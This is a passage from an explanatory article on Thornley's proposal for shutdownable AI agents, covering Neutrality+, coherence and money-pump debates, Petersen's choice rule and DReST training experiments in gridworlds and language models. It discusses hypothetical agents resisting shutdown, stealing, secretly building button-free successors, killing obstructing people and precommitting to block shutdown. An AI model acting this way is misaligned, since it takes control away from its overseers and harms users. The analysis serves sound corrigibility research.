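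1. Start with investing, which is worth $0 in a short trajectory and $3 in a long one. Compare it with a slightly worse lottery that is worth $0 or $2.80 and makes both lengths equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing.
2. Move $1.40 of the second lottery's value from the long trajectory to the short one, so that it is worth $1.40 in either. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this change.
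3. Compare the result with taking the dollar, which is worth $1 in either length. By Neutrality, the agent prefers $1.40 in either.
4. By Transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar.

The condition about mixing lotteries allows the same move when there are more than two lengths.

Neutrality+ implies that the agent has complete preferences between same-length lotteries. If Thornley is right that competent agents will choose only between such lotteries, then an agent at work will always have complete preferences over its options. Its preferential gaps matter because developers instil them in training, and they later lead the agent to ignore the odds of early and late shutdown. (Whether the gaps would last is a separate question.)

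A neutral+ agent acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person might still save for retirement, but would see no point in trying to live longer. The agent can act this way without any false belief, since it can know that disconnecting the button would work and still have no preference about the result. Thornley considers this an advantage over methods that teach an agent something false, such as that shutdown is impossible, because a capable agent might discover the truth.

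### Which of Snyder's conditions the agent gives up

Snyder proved that any agent that satisfies both sane pure bets and weak indifference in every situation must have circular preferences. Neutrality closely resembles weak indifference, but it applies to each trajectory length separately instead of only to shutdown and no shutdown. A neutral+ agent must therefore make some bad pure bets, as in Snyder's war example.

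Let a win for Northland stand for a long trajectory and a win for Southland for a short one. All four actions give each country some chance of winning, so they are same-length lotteries and Neutrality+ applies. The probabilities do not appear in its formula, but the relative scales of the two utility functions act as fixed weights. If the long trajectory has weight $w$ and the short one $1 - w$, the actions score as follows:

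| Action | Score |
| --- | --- |
| NN | $w$ |
| NS | $0.9 - w$ |
| SS | $1 - w$ |
| SN | $w - 0.1$ |

SS always beats NS by 0.1, and NN always beats SN by 0.1, as weak indifference requires. Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer NS to NN, which it does only if $w$ is below 0.45, and SN to SS, which it does only if $w$ is above 0.55. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent always gets at least one bet wrong, and with equal weights it gets both wrong.

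In the library example, an agent with equal weights would spend the morning sorting crates so that it could catalogue more books in the afternoon. It would do this even if it had a 90% chance of being shut down at noon and could expect to catalogue more books in total by starting at once.

These losses are more limited than those of Armstrong's agent, which would accept a bet that loses a million paperclips if it is shut down and gains one if it stays on. A neutral+ agent with equal weights would refuse that bet. If developers gave staying on 99 times the weight of shutdown, the agent would risk up to 99 paperclips to gain one. Developers can therefore limit how unfavourable a bet the agent will accept, although it can still lose a lot when the stakes are high. They can also reduce the losses by setting the weights close to the real odds of shutdown, as long as those odds do not change much.

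### Recklessness

A neutral agent also does things that make its own shutdown likely. Suppose the banking agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. It has a 99% chance of staying on long enough to earn another $100 if it works honestly, but only a 1% chance if it steals. Stealing leaves the account $1 better off whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent steals. On average the user ends up with $3 instead of $100.

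Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about obeying the law as well as making money. If the agent no longer values stolen money, it will prefer honest work given either trajectory length. Many alignment researchers worry that people will have only one chance to get an advanced agent's goals right. Thornley argues that under this proposal, developers have to get only POST right the first time and can correct the agent's other preferences later.

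In the 2024 version, he also argued that some recklessness is unavoidable. Suppose the agent has already annoyed people and can either make $2 and probably be shut down, or make $1 while disabling its button. The amounts and probabilities can be the same as in the choice between stealing and honest work. An agent that cares only about how much money it makes at each timestep must treat the two choices alike, so an agent that leaves the button alone will also steal.

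Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that they will be better off not having paid, whether or not they go to jail. Thornley replies that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who cares which of the two outcomes they get. But the people who use the agent often care how long it runs. Thorstad points out that their loss has no upper limit, since the agent will not act to extend its run however much it could achieve with more time. He calls this a "safety tax" and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown.

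### When resisting does not look costly

Thornley discusses two kinds of situation in which ReSIC fails. In one, the paperclip agent builds its factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent has used no resources to resist shutdown, so Neutrality does not deter it. Thornley thinks this is easy to prevent, because the agent would not interfere with a button placed anywhere else. People can install several shutdown mechanisms, and the agent is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

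The other kind of situation arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose that if it resists shutdown and stays on, it will conclude that it can make 10 paperclips at the next timestep instead of 2. If shutdown comes early, allowing it is still better, by 1 paperclip to 0. If shutdown comes later, resisting is now better, by 10 to 3. Neutrality no longer settles the choice, and with equal weights Neutrality+ requires the agent to resist, since resisting scores 10 and allowing scores 4.

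Thornley expects that the evidence will usually favour allowing shutdown. If an agent lets people shut it down and they don't, it learns that they are willing to let it pursue its goals, and he thinks agents will be less sure of that than of their own power. He also argues that surviving after hardly trying to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of staying on only from 10% to 10.01%, but Neutrality leads the agent to choose it because it would then expect 11 paperclips instead of 10. Developers can also give agents more reason not to resist, for example by training even a weak dislike of resisting or by refusing to trade with agents that do.

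### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found that Armstrong's agent would arrange to be shut down when things go badly and to be left running when they go well. In 2024, Thornley hoped to find an additional principle that would prevent this. In the 2025 paper, he accepts that neutral+ agents also sometimes do this.

In his example, the agent earns $2 over the first two timesteps, and a coin toss decides what happens next. If the toss goes badly, the agent stays on for a third timestep but earns nothing more. If the toss goes well, it could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will protect it from shutdown if the toss goes well. If the agent is shut down early, it has $2 with or without the robot. If it is shut down later, it has $2.50 on average without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot increases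 the share of long trajectories that follow a good toss. The agent therefore builds the robot if doing so costs nothing.

With equal weights, the agent would not build the robot if it cost more than about 42 cents. The agent also has to build the robot before the coin toss, because afterwards it knows how the coin landed, and paying to resist would again only shift probability between lengths.

When a precommitment of this kind is easy enough to be worthwhile, a neutral agent makes it in the easiest way. Thornley expects it to do so openly, because concealment takes effort and the agent will not spend effort to avoid an early shutdown. People could then notice the robot and shut the agent down. If the easiest way happens to be secret, he expects the agent to arrange to shut itself down after any news except the very best. That gets the agent most of what it could gain by managing the news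 and is fairly harmless.

### Successors and obstacles

Soares and colleagues also worried about the agents that an agent builds. A neutral agent might build helpers because they produce more paperclips, and the helpers might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest helper to make is a copy of the agent itself, which would also be neutral. To produce a capable helper that is not neutral, the agent would probably have to set up a training process and would then have its own alignment problem. He also thinks people could watch for this more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown. But he conceded to a commenter that it is hard to ensure that an agent always prefers to build helpers that people can shut down.

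The reviewer of the 2024 version described a more troubling case, in which a paperclip agent secretly builds a successor that has no shutdown button. Secrecy makes the agent's own shutdown less likely, but the agent would not give anything up for that. It has another reason to be secretive, because people who knew about the successor would fight it even if they had not shut the agent down. Given that the agent stays on, secrecy therefore leads to more paperclips, and Neutrality does not rule it out.

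Thornley called this a nice point and said he would think more about such cases. His initial answer was that if an agent openly does what it wants and people leave it running, those people are probably more cooperative than the agent had thought. The reviewer found it very unclear what the agent should conclude from something so unlikely. This is a difficulty for the proposal because a neutral+ agent does not give a trajectory length less weight when that length becomes improbable. Its behavior may therefore depend on what would happen if people watched it do something terrible and then let it carry on, a situation it is unlikely ever to see in training.

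A similar problem arises with obstacles. Thornley wants agents to protect themselves from harm other than shutdown, such as being hit by a car. Shutdown means receiving a particular signal, so an accident does not change the trajectory length. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot expects to be shut down at the fifth timestep whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of getting 4 units of utility or none, an average of 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it is certain to get 3, so a neutral robot waits.

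A commenter on the later paper pointed out that people can be obstacles too. A paperclip agent might send a drone to kill somebody standing where it wants to build a factory, and hide its plans so nobody brings the drone down. Preparing to overcome human opposition can look a lot like resisting shutdown, even if the agent has no preference about when it shuts down. The commenter also suggested that an agent used to getting around obstacles might start to treat shutdown as another one.

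Thornley answered that the agent gains from secrecy only if people who discovered the drone would fight it without shutting down the agent. He thinks they would shut the agent down. That seems likely if the people who find the drone also control the shutdown button, but less so if they work for a different company or don't know which agent sent it. He expects training in POST and Neutrality+ to keep an agent that learns to avoid obstacles from also learning to avoid shutdown. He compared this to training a model to misbehave when it sees "2024" but not when it sees "2023".

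Another commenter on the 2024 version imagined an agent in training that can end its task at a certain point or continue for ten more steps. To earn a reward for varied trajectory lengths, it might pick a length at random at the start and then plan around it. If a man standing by the button sometimes presses it on a whim, he could ruin the plan, so the commenter expected the agent to kill him. A neutral agent would not, because killing him would take effort and only change the odds of the two lengths. The commenter's agent chooses its length at random but is not neutral. ILPACS is meant to exclude such agents, so the proposal works only if training produces agents that satisfy ILPACS as well as choosing at random.

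## Would an agent repair its incomplete preferences?

Thornley's proposal works only while the agent keeps its preferential gaps. Many alignment researchers had long argued that a capable agent would not keep them, because others could exploit them to make it take losses. On this view, an agent that could retrain itself or build a successor would fill in the gaps and become an expected utility maximiser, which tends to interfere with its shutdown button.

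### The older view

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, or else have "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources. Alignment researchers call this the coherence argument. In Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a person with circular preferences over cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Any consistent ranking would stop the circling, so Yudkowsky does not say which city the person should prefer. He presents the example as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all support expected utility.

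The argument about AI has two premises. The first is that an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way it cares about. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies. It follows that such agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

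Some versions of the argument were more cautious. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a similar position, and allows that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose out.

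### A money pump and a way out

The standard argument against preferential gaps is a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Suppose someone with Thornley's taste in ice cream has mint with chocolate chips. A seller offers to swap it for pistachio, and they might accept, since they have no preference between the two. The seller then offers plain mint for the pistachio. They have no preference here either, so they might accept again. They now have plain mint, although they prefer the mint with chips and could have kept it.

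An agent that satisfies POST could make the same mistake. It might exchange a long trajectory with 100 books for a short one with 20, and then exchange the short one for a long one with 90.

Thornley, writing as EJT, answered in February 2023 in *There are no coherence theorems*. He reviewed the theorems people usually cite and found that none supports the first premise. Under the best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and two further conditions. The theorem does not cover losses. Another, the Complete Class Theorem, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes Completeness. The case for Completeness therefore depends on money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions.

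Chang's pump assumes that the person ignores what they have already turned down. Nothing forces them to accept both swaps, and Thornley proposes a rule that stops them from doing so by ruling out any option worse than one they turned down earlier. Under this rule, someone who has given up mint with chips for pistachio will refuse plain mint. They still have no preference between pistachio and plain mint, and on another day they might choose either.

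Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving it with C, which is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have seen this and taken A.

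The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a more elaborate money pump in which the agent's preferences seem to force it into a loss. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do. Predicting that an AI will be caught in this pump requires assuming that it will ignore its past choices, and Thornley sees no reason to expect that when remembering them would protect it.

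### Replies from alignment researchers

Much of the discussion under the post was about its title. One commenter objected that the theorems are real and obviously relevant to coherence, and compared the post to an essay called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that merely questioned the assumptions of such theorems. Thornley answered that people could use the term however they liked, but that citing these theorems as proof of the first premise was a mistake.

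Yudkowsky offered a money-pump argument as the missing theorem. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete the pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley replied that an agent following his rule would refuse the swap that completed the pump.

Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but did not choose dominated strategies. He compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. His own example was an agent, as powerful as you like, that prefers A to a worse version of A but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do in particular situations, and added that an agent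 can also lose by passing up free money. Another commenter pointed out that someone with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana can still swap the apple for the banana and $10,000.

Others found problems with the rule itself. One commenter described an agent that turns down X for a gamble that is better on average and gets a bad result. If somebody then offers it a slightly worse version of X, which is still better than what it has, under the rule it must refuse. Thornley agreed that this was wrong and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new in the meantime.

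He conceded more about his assumption that the agent knows what trades are coming. He had assumed this because an agent that loses out through ignorance has no reason to blame its preferences. Later in the thread, he wrote that he had become less convinced that the assumption was reasonable for predicting what advanced AI would do.

The most serious challenge was that an agent that remembers its past choices and stays consistent with them may look more and more like an agent with complete preferences. If the library agent turns down a long trajectory with 100 books for a short one with 20, it must then act as if it prefers the short trajectory to a long one with 90. It can still lack a preference between the short trajectory and a long one with 100 or 110, but each choice may further limit what it can choose later. Thornley conceded that after enough varied choices, the agent must act as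 if its preferences are complete, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen.

He also accepted that expected utility maximisers might be a simple and natural kind of agent, so that people trying to build a powerful agent would probably end up with something close to one. He disputed a different claim, that a powerful agent with incomplete preferences would later turn itself into a maximiser to avoid being exploited. This claim threatens his shutdown proposal, in which developers would deliberately train agents to have incomplete preferences.

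### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth it

Adam Bales examines the coherence argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), an article in the journal issue on AI safety. He accepts more of the first premise than Thornley does. He thinks money pumps can support Completeness, and that the gap is in the case for Continuity, a condition about trading small risks against sure things. An agent that violates Continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of some disaster, which may be odd but isn't a guaranteed loss.

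Bales mainly disputes the second premise, that advanced AI will make itself impossible to exploit. A money pump does harm only if somebody runs it, and that person would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods involved. Even then, consistent preferences would offer little protection, because people usually exploit each other by other means, such as fraud, threats and better information. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets.

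Avoiding exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort could be better spent on something else, such as improving the agent's reasoning about finance. Making every choice fit one utility function may require an impractical amount of computation. An agent that corrects its successor's preferences may also dislike the result. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it must change at least one of these preferences in its successor. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original agent will see as paying to make things worse.

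The last point applies to preferential gaps too. If a library agent that satisfies POST built a successor that preferred long trajectories, the successor might sacrifice books to avoid being shut down, and the original agent would consider those books wasted.

Bales thinks the pressure towards coherence may push advanced AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it often meets or where others are likely to exploit it. But he points out that we can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we know something about its utility function. Even someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple could be maximising a utility function that values having each item at a particular time.

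### The agent as a committee

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with incomplete preferences would often stand to gain by completing them, even if nobody was trying to exploit it.

Their argument treats the agent as a committee. Each member has complete preferences, and the agent makes a trade only if no member objects. A preferential gap is then a disagreement between members. Wentworth had suggested in an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, that an agent with gaps could avoid money pumps by trading only for things it strictly prefers. Thornley had noticed that this rule can keep the agent from getting something it prefers. If it has plain mint and can swap it for pistachio, then the pistachio for mint with chips, it refuses the first swap and never gets the mint with chips.

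Committee members could avoid such losses by making deals. Wentworth gives a short version of the argument in *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, with three outcomes that fit the library example. Suppose the committee has two members, one that favours staying on and one that favours shutdown, with these utilities:

| Outcome | Member favouring staying on | Member favouring shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
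| Long trajectory, 100 books | 3 | 2 |
| Long trajectory, 90 books | 2 | 1 |
| Short trajectory, 20 books | 1 | 3 |

Both members prefer 100 books to 90, but they disagree about whether the short trajectory is better than the long ones. The agent therefore has the preferences that POST requires.

Now suppose slow days and busy days are equally common. On a slow day, the librarians will leave the agent running and it will catalogue 90 books, but it could get them to press the shutdown button after 20. On a busy day, the librarians will press the button after 20 books, but the agent could prevent this and catalogue 100. If the members decide each case separately, one of them always objects to interfering, so the agent never interferes. The member favouring staying on gets 1.5 on average, and the member favouring shutdown gets 2.

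The members do better if they agree in advance to interfere on both kinds of day. The agent then gets itself shut down on slow days and stays on for busy ones, which raises the averages to 2 and 2.5. It is still shut down early on half of all days, but its long trajectories now yield 100 books instead of 90.

If slow days were twice as common as busy ones, the agent could keep the overall chance of early shutdown the same by tossing a coin on each slow day and causing a press only on heads. Once the members have made every deal of this kind, the committee acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and therefore as if it has complete preferences.

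A commenter asked why this would be bad if the chance of a press stayed the same. The reply was that people want the button so they can decide when the agent shuts down. An agent takes that decision away from them both when it causes a press they don't want and when it prevents one they do.

### Petersen's choice rule

The committee argument depends on how an agent with incomplete preferences makes decisions. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen set out to show that a better decision rule would let an agent avoid all such losses without completing its preferences. Petersen wrote the paper in a summer programme for new alignment researchers and discussed drafts with Thornley and Wentworth.

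His starting point was Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley (2015). That paper, *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require complete preferences. The rule first eliminates every option that is worse than another available one, then any option that the agent regards as exactly as good as an eliminated one. For example, if you prefer mint with chips to plain mint, and are indifferent between plain mint and vanilla, the rule eliminates both plain mint and vanilla. The second step matters for agents whose preferences are not fully transitive, because they might not prefer mint with chips to vanilla.

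Petersen extended this to sequences of choices and called the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans instead of single steps, and follows any currently acceptable plan that was not worse at an earlier point than another currently acceptable plan. In Chang's pump, it can keep the mint with chips or swap it for pistachio, but it never ends up with plain mint. If it starts with plain mint and the swaps lead to something better, it ends up with pistachio or mint with chips. It therefore avoids the loss that Wentworth's earlier rule allowed.

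Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies by following this rule, which keeps it from ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, but they must not contain a circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The proofs cover agents that work backwards from their predicted later choices and agents that make a new plan at every step. For agents that replan, the chance of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For agents that make a plan and stick to it, the result is almost immediate. The results hold under uncertainty as well as certainty.

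### Whether repeated choice fills the gaps

An agent could use this rule, avoid every loss, and still come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen coined the term "trammelling" for this, and commenters on Thornley's post had already raised the same worry.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows what choices it will face. He and Eric Chen liken the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule was free to choose either at the start, and it has not acquired a preference for hay.

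The case is harder when an agent faces choices it did not foresee. Suppose someone trades mint with chips for pistachio, expecting no further choices, and is then offered plain mint for the pistachio. To avoid ending up with something worse than they started with, they must keep the pistachio, even though they have no preference between it and plain mint. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, but he proves that it can happen only when unforeseen choices bring new options, and that even then it is limited.

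The limit depends on how the options divide into groups. If the agent can compare all the options within a group but none across groups, its choice stays open between at least one option from each group, however many choices it makes. In the ice cream example, the mints form one group and pistachio another, so the choice between mint with chips and pistachio stays open.

If an agent satisfies POST and has complete preferences within each length, each trajectory length forms a group. The theorem then guarantees that the agent will always have an open choice between the best trajectories of each length. It does not guarantee this for other trajectories, and an agent will often have to choose between those. Petersen writes that the preferences will never become fully complete, so the question is whether the gaps disappear "in a way that matters". He leaves out cases that combine unforeseen choices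 with chance events, and notes that the mule argument is conceptual and not a proof.

Wentworth objected to the paper's mule argument a couple of months later. He wrote that shutdown depends on how the agent behaves after choosing a plan, not on whether it could have chosen another at the start. An agent might pick at random between a plan in which somebody presses the button and a plan in which nobody does, and then stop people from changing the outcome. Wentworth thought that Petersen's rule made all the trammelling happen at the start instead of preventing it. Petersen answered that the options open to the agent at the start show where its preferences have gaps, and that it was not obvious how trammelling would threaten Thornley's proposal.

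Part of the disagreement was over what "lacking a preference" means. Thornley and Petersen take it to mean that the agent might choose either option, while Wentworth takes it to mean that the agent will not give up one to get the other. A mule that chooses at random between hay and water lacks a preference in the first sense, but if it kicks anyone who moves the hay after it has chosen, it has a preference in the second. The second sense is closer to what people want from an agent with a shutdown button. Thornley's condition that the agent will not give anything up to shift probabilities is supposed to connect the two.

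### What filled gaps would do to shutdown

Thornley discussed trammelling in the comments on Wentworth's post in late 2023. He conceded that agents with incomplete preferences must stick to a plan to avoid money pumps, and that an observer can then always interpret them as having completed their preferences. But he did not think this would make them resist shutdown.

Thornley argued that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse a preference the agent already has. The paperclip agent, for example, prefers allowing shutdown because it then makes one more paperclip, whether the trajectory is short or long. For trammelling to change this, the agent would need to have earlier chosen a guaranteed long trajectory with 2 paperclips (a possible result of resisting) over a guaranteed short one with 1 (a possible result of allowing shutdown). To face that choice, it must have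 been sure of each option's length, ruling out a long trajectory if it chose the short one. Later, it would have to treat a length it had ruled out as possible again. Thornley expects competent agents not to do this, because they rule out only contradictions.

Wentworth became "reasonably optimistic" that someone could overcome the problem, but he did not think a different decision rule would be enough. An agent whose designers built preference gaps into its decision rule can still behave as if it has none, and he wanted to know whether the gaps would reliably show up in its behaviour. He continued to defend coherence arguments more generally. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth 2024) presents a theorem for a simplified world where the result of each action is certain and value depends on the state of the world at a final time.

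Thornley's reply covers gaps that past choices have filled, but the committee members can make their deal without any gaps being filled. Suppose the library agent is neutral in Thornley's sense and can commit itself before it knows whether the day will be slow or busy. A short trajectory yields 20 books with or without the commitment, while a long one yields 100 with it and 90 without it. The commitment is as good given a short trajectory and better given a long one, so Neutrality requires the agent to make it if it gives up nothing by doing so. If the agent gives both lengths equal weight, it will give up as many as five books to make the commitment.

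This is a case of managing the news, which Thornley's 2025 paper says his agents will sometimes do. An agent can therefore keep all the gaps in its preferences and still have reason to interfere with its shutdown button.

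## Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Whether agents would keep their preferential gaps matters only if developers can produce such gaps, and ordinary training tends to prevent them. An agent learns to repeat whatever earns the most reward, so if long trajectories earn more than short ones, it learns to choose a long one every time. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length.

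### How the reward works

Researchers first tested DReST in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The board has one coin worth 2 and another worth 4. The agent shuts down after two moves unless it enters a square called the shutdown-delay button, which gives it a third move. It can either collect the smaller coin in two moves or press the button and collect the larger coin in three.

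An agent rewarded with the value of each coin would learn to press the button every time. Under DReST, the agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row. It has no memory of earlier rounds and cannot tell which round it is in. (The papers call a round a mini-episode and the whole series a meta-episode.) In round $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

$$r(c)=\lambda^{a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

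The other symbols are:

- $m$, the largest total value of coins the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose. Because of this division, the best short trajectory and the best long one both earn 1 before any discount.
- $a$, the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose that same length.
- $k$, the number of lengths available, which is 2 in the example.
- $\lambda$, a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how sharply repetition lowers the reward.

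An agent that spread its choices evenly would have chosen each length $(i-1)/k$ times by round $i$. If the agent has already chosen the current length more often than that, the exponent is positive and the reward shrinks; if less often, the reward grows.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent always collects the best coin available for the length it chooses. In round 2, if the agent repeats its first choice, $a$ is 1 and its reward is $0.9^{0.5}$, or about 0.95. If it switches, $a$ is 0 and its reward is $0.9^{-0.5}$, or about 1.05. The table extends the calculation to two more rounds, with each total rounded after adding.

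| Round | Always the long trajectory | Alternating long and short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 |

An agent that cannot tell the rounds apart cannot deliberately alternate, but it can choose by tossing a fair coin, which would earn it about 4.01 on average over the four rounds. The advantage of choosing at random grows in a longer series. Over 32 rounds, an agent that always chose the long trajectory would earn about 15.9, and one that tossed a coin would earn about 32.7 on average.

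The agent earns more by collecting the better coin, whichever round length it chooses. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one round, an agent that maximises its expected DReST reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as it can at each length.

Trainers have to balance $\lambda$ against the number of rounds. Cullen and colleagues found that if $\lambda$ is very close to 1 or there are very few rounds, the agent has little reason to vary its choices. If $\lambda$ is low and there are many rounds, the discount can become so extreme that training is unstable. They settled on $\lambda = 0.9$ and 32 rounds for their gridworld agents.

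### Scores for neutrality and usefulness

The experiments use two scores. The neutrality score measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over trajectory lengths. If $\Pr(l)$ is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length $l$, then

$$\text{neutrality}=-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

This is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. With two possible lengths, it runs from 0 to 1. An agent that presses the shutdown-delay button half the time scores 1, one that presses it 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always presses it scores 0.

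The usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent can expect to collect, given the length it chooses:

$$\text{usefulness}=\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{E[C\mid l]}{\max E[C\mid l]}$$

Here $C$ is the total value of the coins the agent collects, and the denominator is the most any agent could expect to collect in a trajectory of length $l$. Suppose an agent presses the button half the time and always collects the larger coin when it does. When it doesn't, it collects the smaller coin only half the time. Its usefulness is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5$, or 0.75.

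This score is not a measure of total output. An agent that tosses a coin between the two lengths and then plays perfectly collects coins worth 3 on average, while one that always presses the button collects 4, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They don't use it because an agent could maximise it only by always choosing the longer trajectory, which is the kind of preference they want to prevent. (Thorstad objects to how much output this could sacrifice.)

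Training an agent never to press the button that delays shutdown may be less safe than it seems. Thornley and colleagues point out that such an agent would prefer short trajectories, and a more capable agent with that preference might give something up to hasten its own shutdown.

The neutrality score measures only how randomly an agent chooses when it knows the trajectory length each option will give it. Thornley's argument that agents will allow shutdown depends on Neutrality, a separate condition that an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Neutrality requires separate tests.

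### Simple agents in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues released their first results in 2024 and published them in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. Their agents used a table with the probability of each move in each situation, rather than a neural network. The main gridworld had coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and a button that extended the trajectory from four moves to eight. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default agents" for 131,072 rounds each. The default agents' reward was the value of each coin they collected.

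The default agents almost always pressed the button and then collected the coin worth 3. Their average neutrality was 0.199, which corresponds to choosing the less common length about 3% of the time, and their usefulness was 0.936. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They scored 0.995 on neutrality and 0.900 on usefulness, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents.

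To use the formula, trainers must know $m$, the best result possible at each length. That is easy to work out in a small gridworld but may be impossible for an agent doing complicated work in the real world. Thornley and colleagues therefore also trained agents without dividing by $m$, in a gridworld where one coin was always worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of $m$ may be good enough. A score of 0.5 still allows an agent to choose one length 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues think this is random enough for their argument, because an agent that leaves its trajectory length even partly to chance would be foolish to give something up to change the odds.

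Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each gridworld, so their results don't fully establish that DReST produces incomplete preferences. Ruling out indifference requires showing that the same agent keeps choosing at random after one of the options improves. In one gridworld, DReST agents chose at random between a short trajectory with a coin worth 1 and a long trajectory with a coin worth 1. In another, they chose at random between a short trajectory with a coin worth 1 and a long one with a coin worth 2, though they reliably preferred that long trajectory to a long one with a coin worth 1. Together these choices fit the pattern of a preferential gap, but no single agent made all of them. The researchers expected that one agent trained on many gridworlds would show the whole pattern.

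### Agents in unfamiliar gridworlds

Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained neural-network agents on many gridworlds at once, using two common algorithms, PPO and A2C. They made 976 training gridworlds by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 designs. They then tested the agents on 200 gridworlds based on designs not used in training.

| Agent | Neutrality in new gridworlds | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Usefulness in training gridworlds |
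| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, default | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| A2C, default | 0.000 | 0.635 | 0.911 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.921 |

An agent that scored about 0.76 in every gridworld would choose one length 78% of the time and the other 22%. The scores in the table are averages, so the agents may have chosen almost evenly in some gridworlds and hardly varied their choices in others.

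Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were also more useful than the default agents in new gridworlds. They suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds. The comparison may slightly favour DReST, because for PPO they tried 48 combinations of training settings with DReST and only 18 with the default reward. Short trajectories may also be easier to play well, in which case DReST agents would be more useful just because they choose short trajectories more often.

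The agents needed varied training to stay neutral in unfamiliar gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues trained some PPO agents with DReST on only the 34 original designs. After 20 million moves, these agents scored 0.85 on neutrality in the training gridworlds but only 0.52 in new ones. Agents trained on all 976 training gridworlds scored 0.80 in those and 0.81 in new ones. An agent with narrow training can therefore seem neutral during training but be much less neutral in situations its developers did not foresee, which is where the method is meant to keep it safe.

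### The language models and the October correction

The same group also trained language models with DReST. In the first version of the experiment, from April 2026, they described gridworlds in words to a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and listed five trajectories it could choose. After training, the model chose the best short trajectory and the best long one almost equally often.

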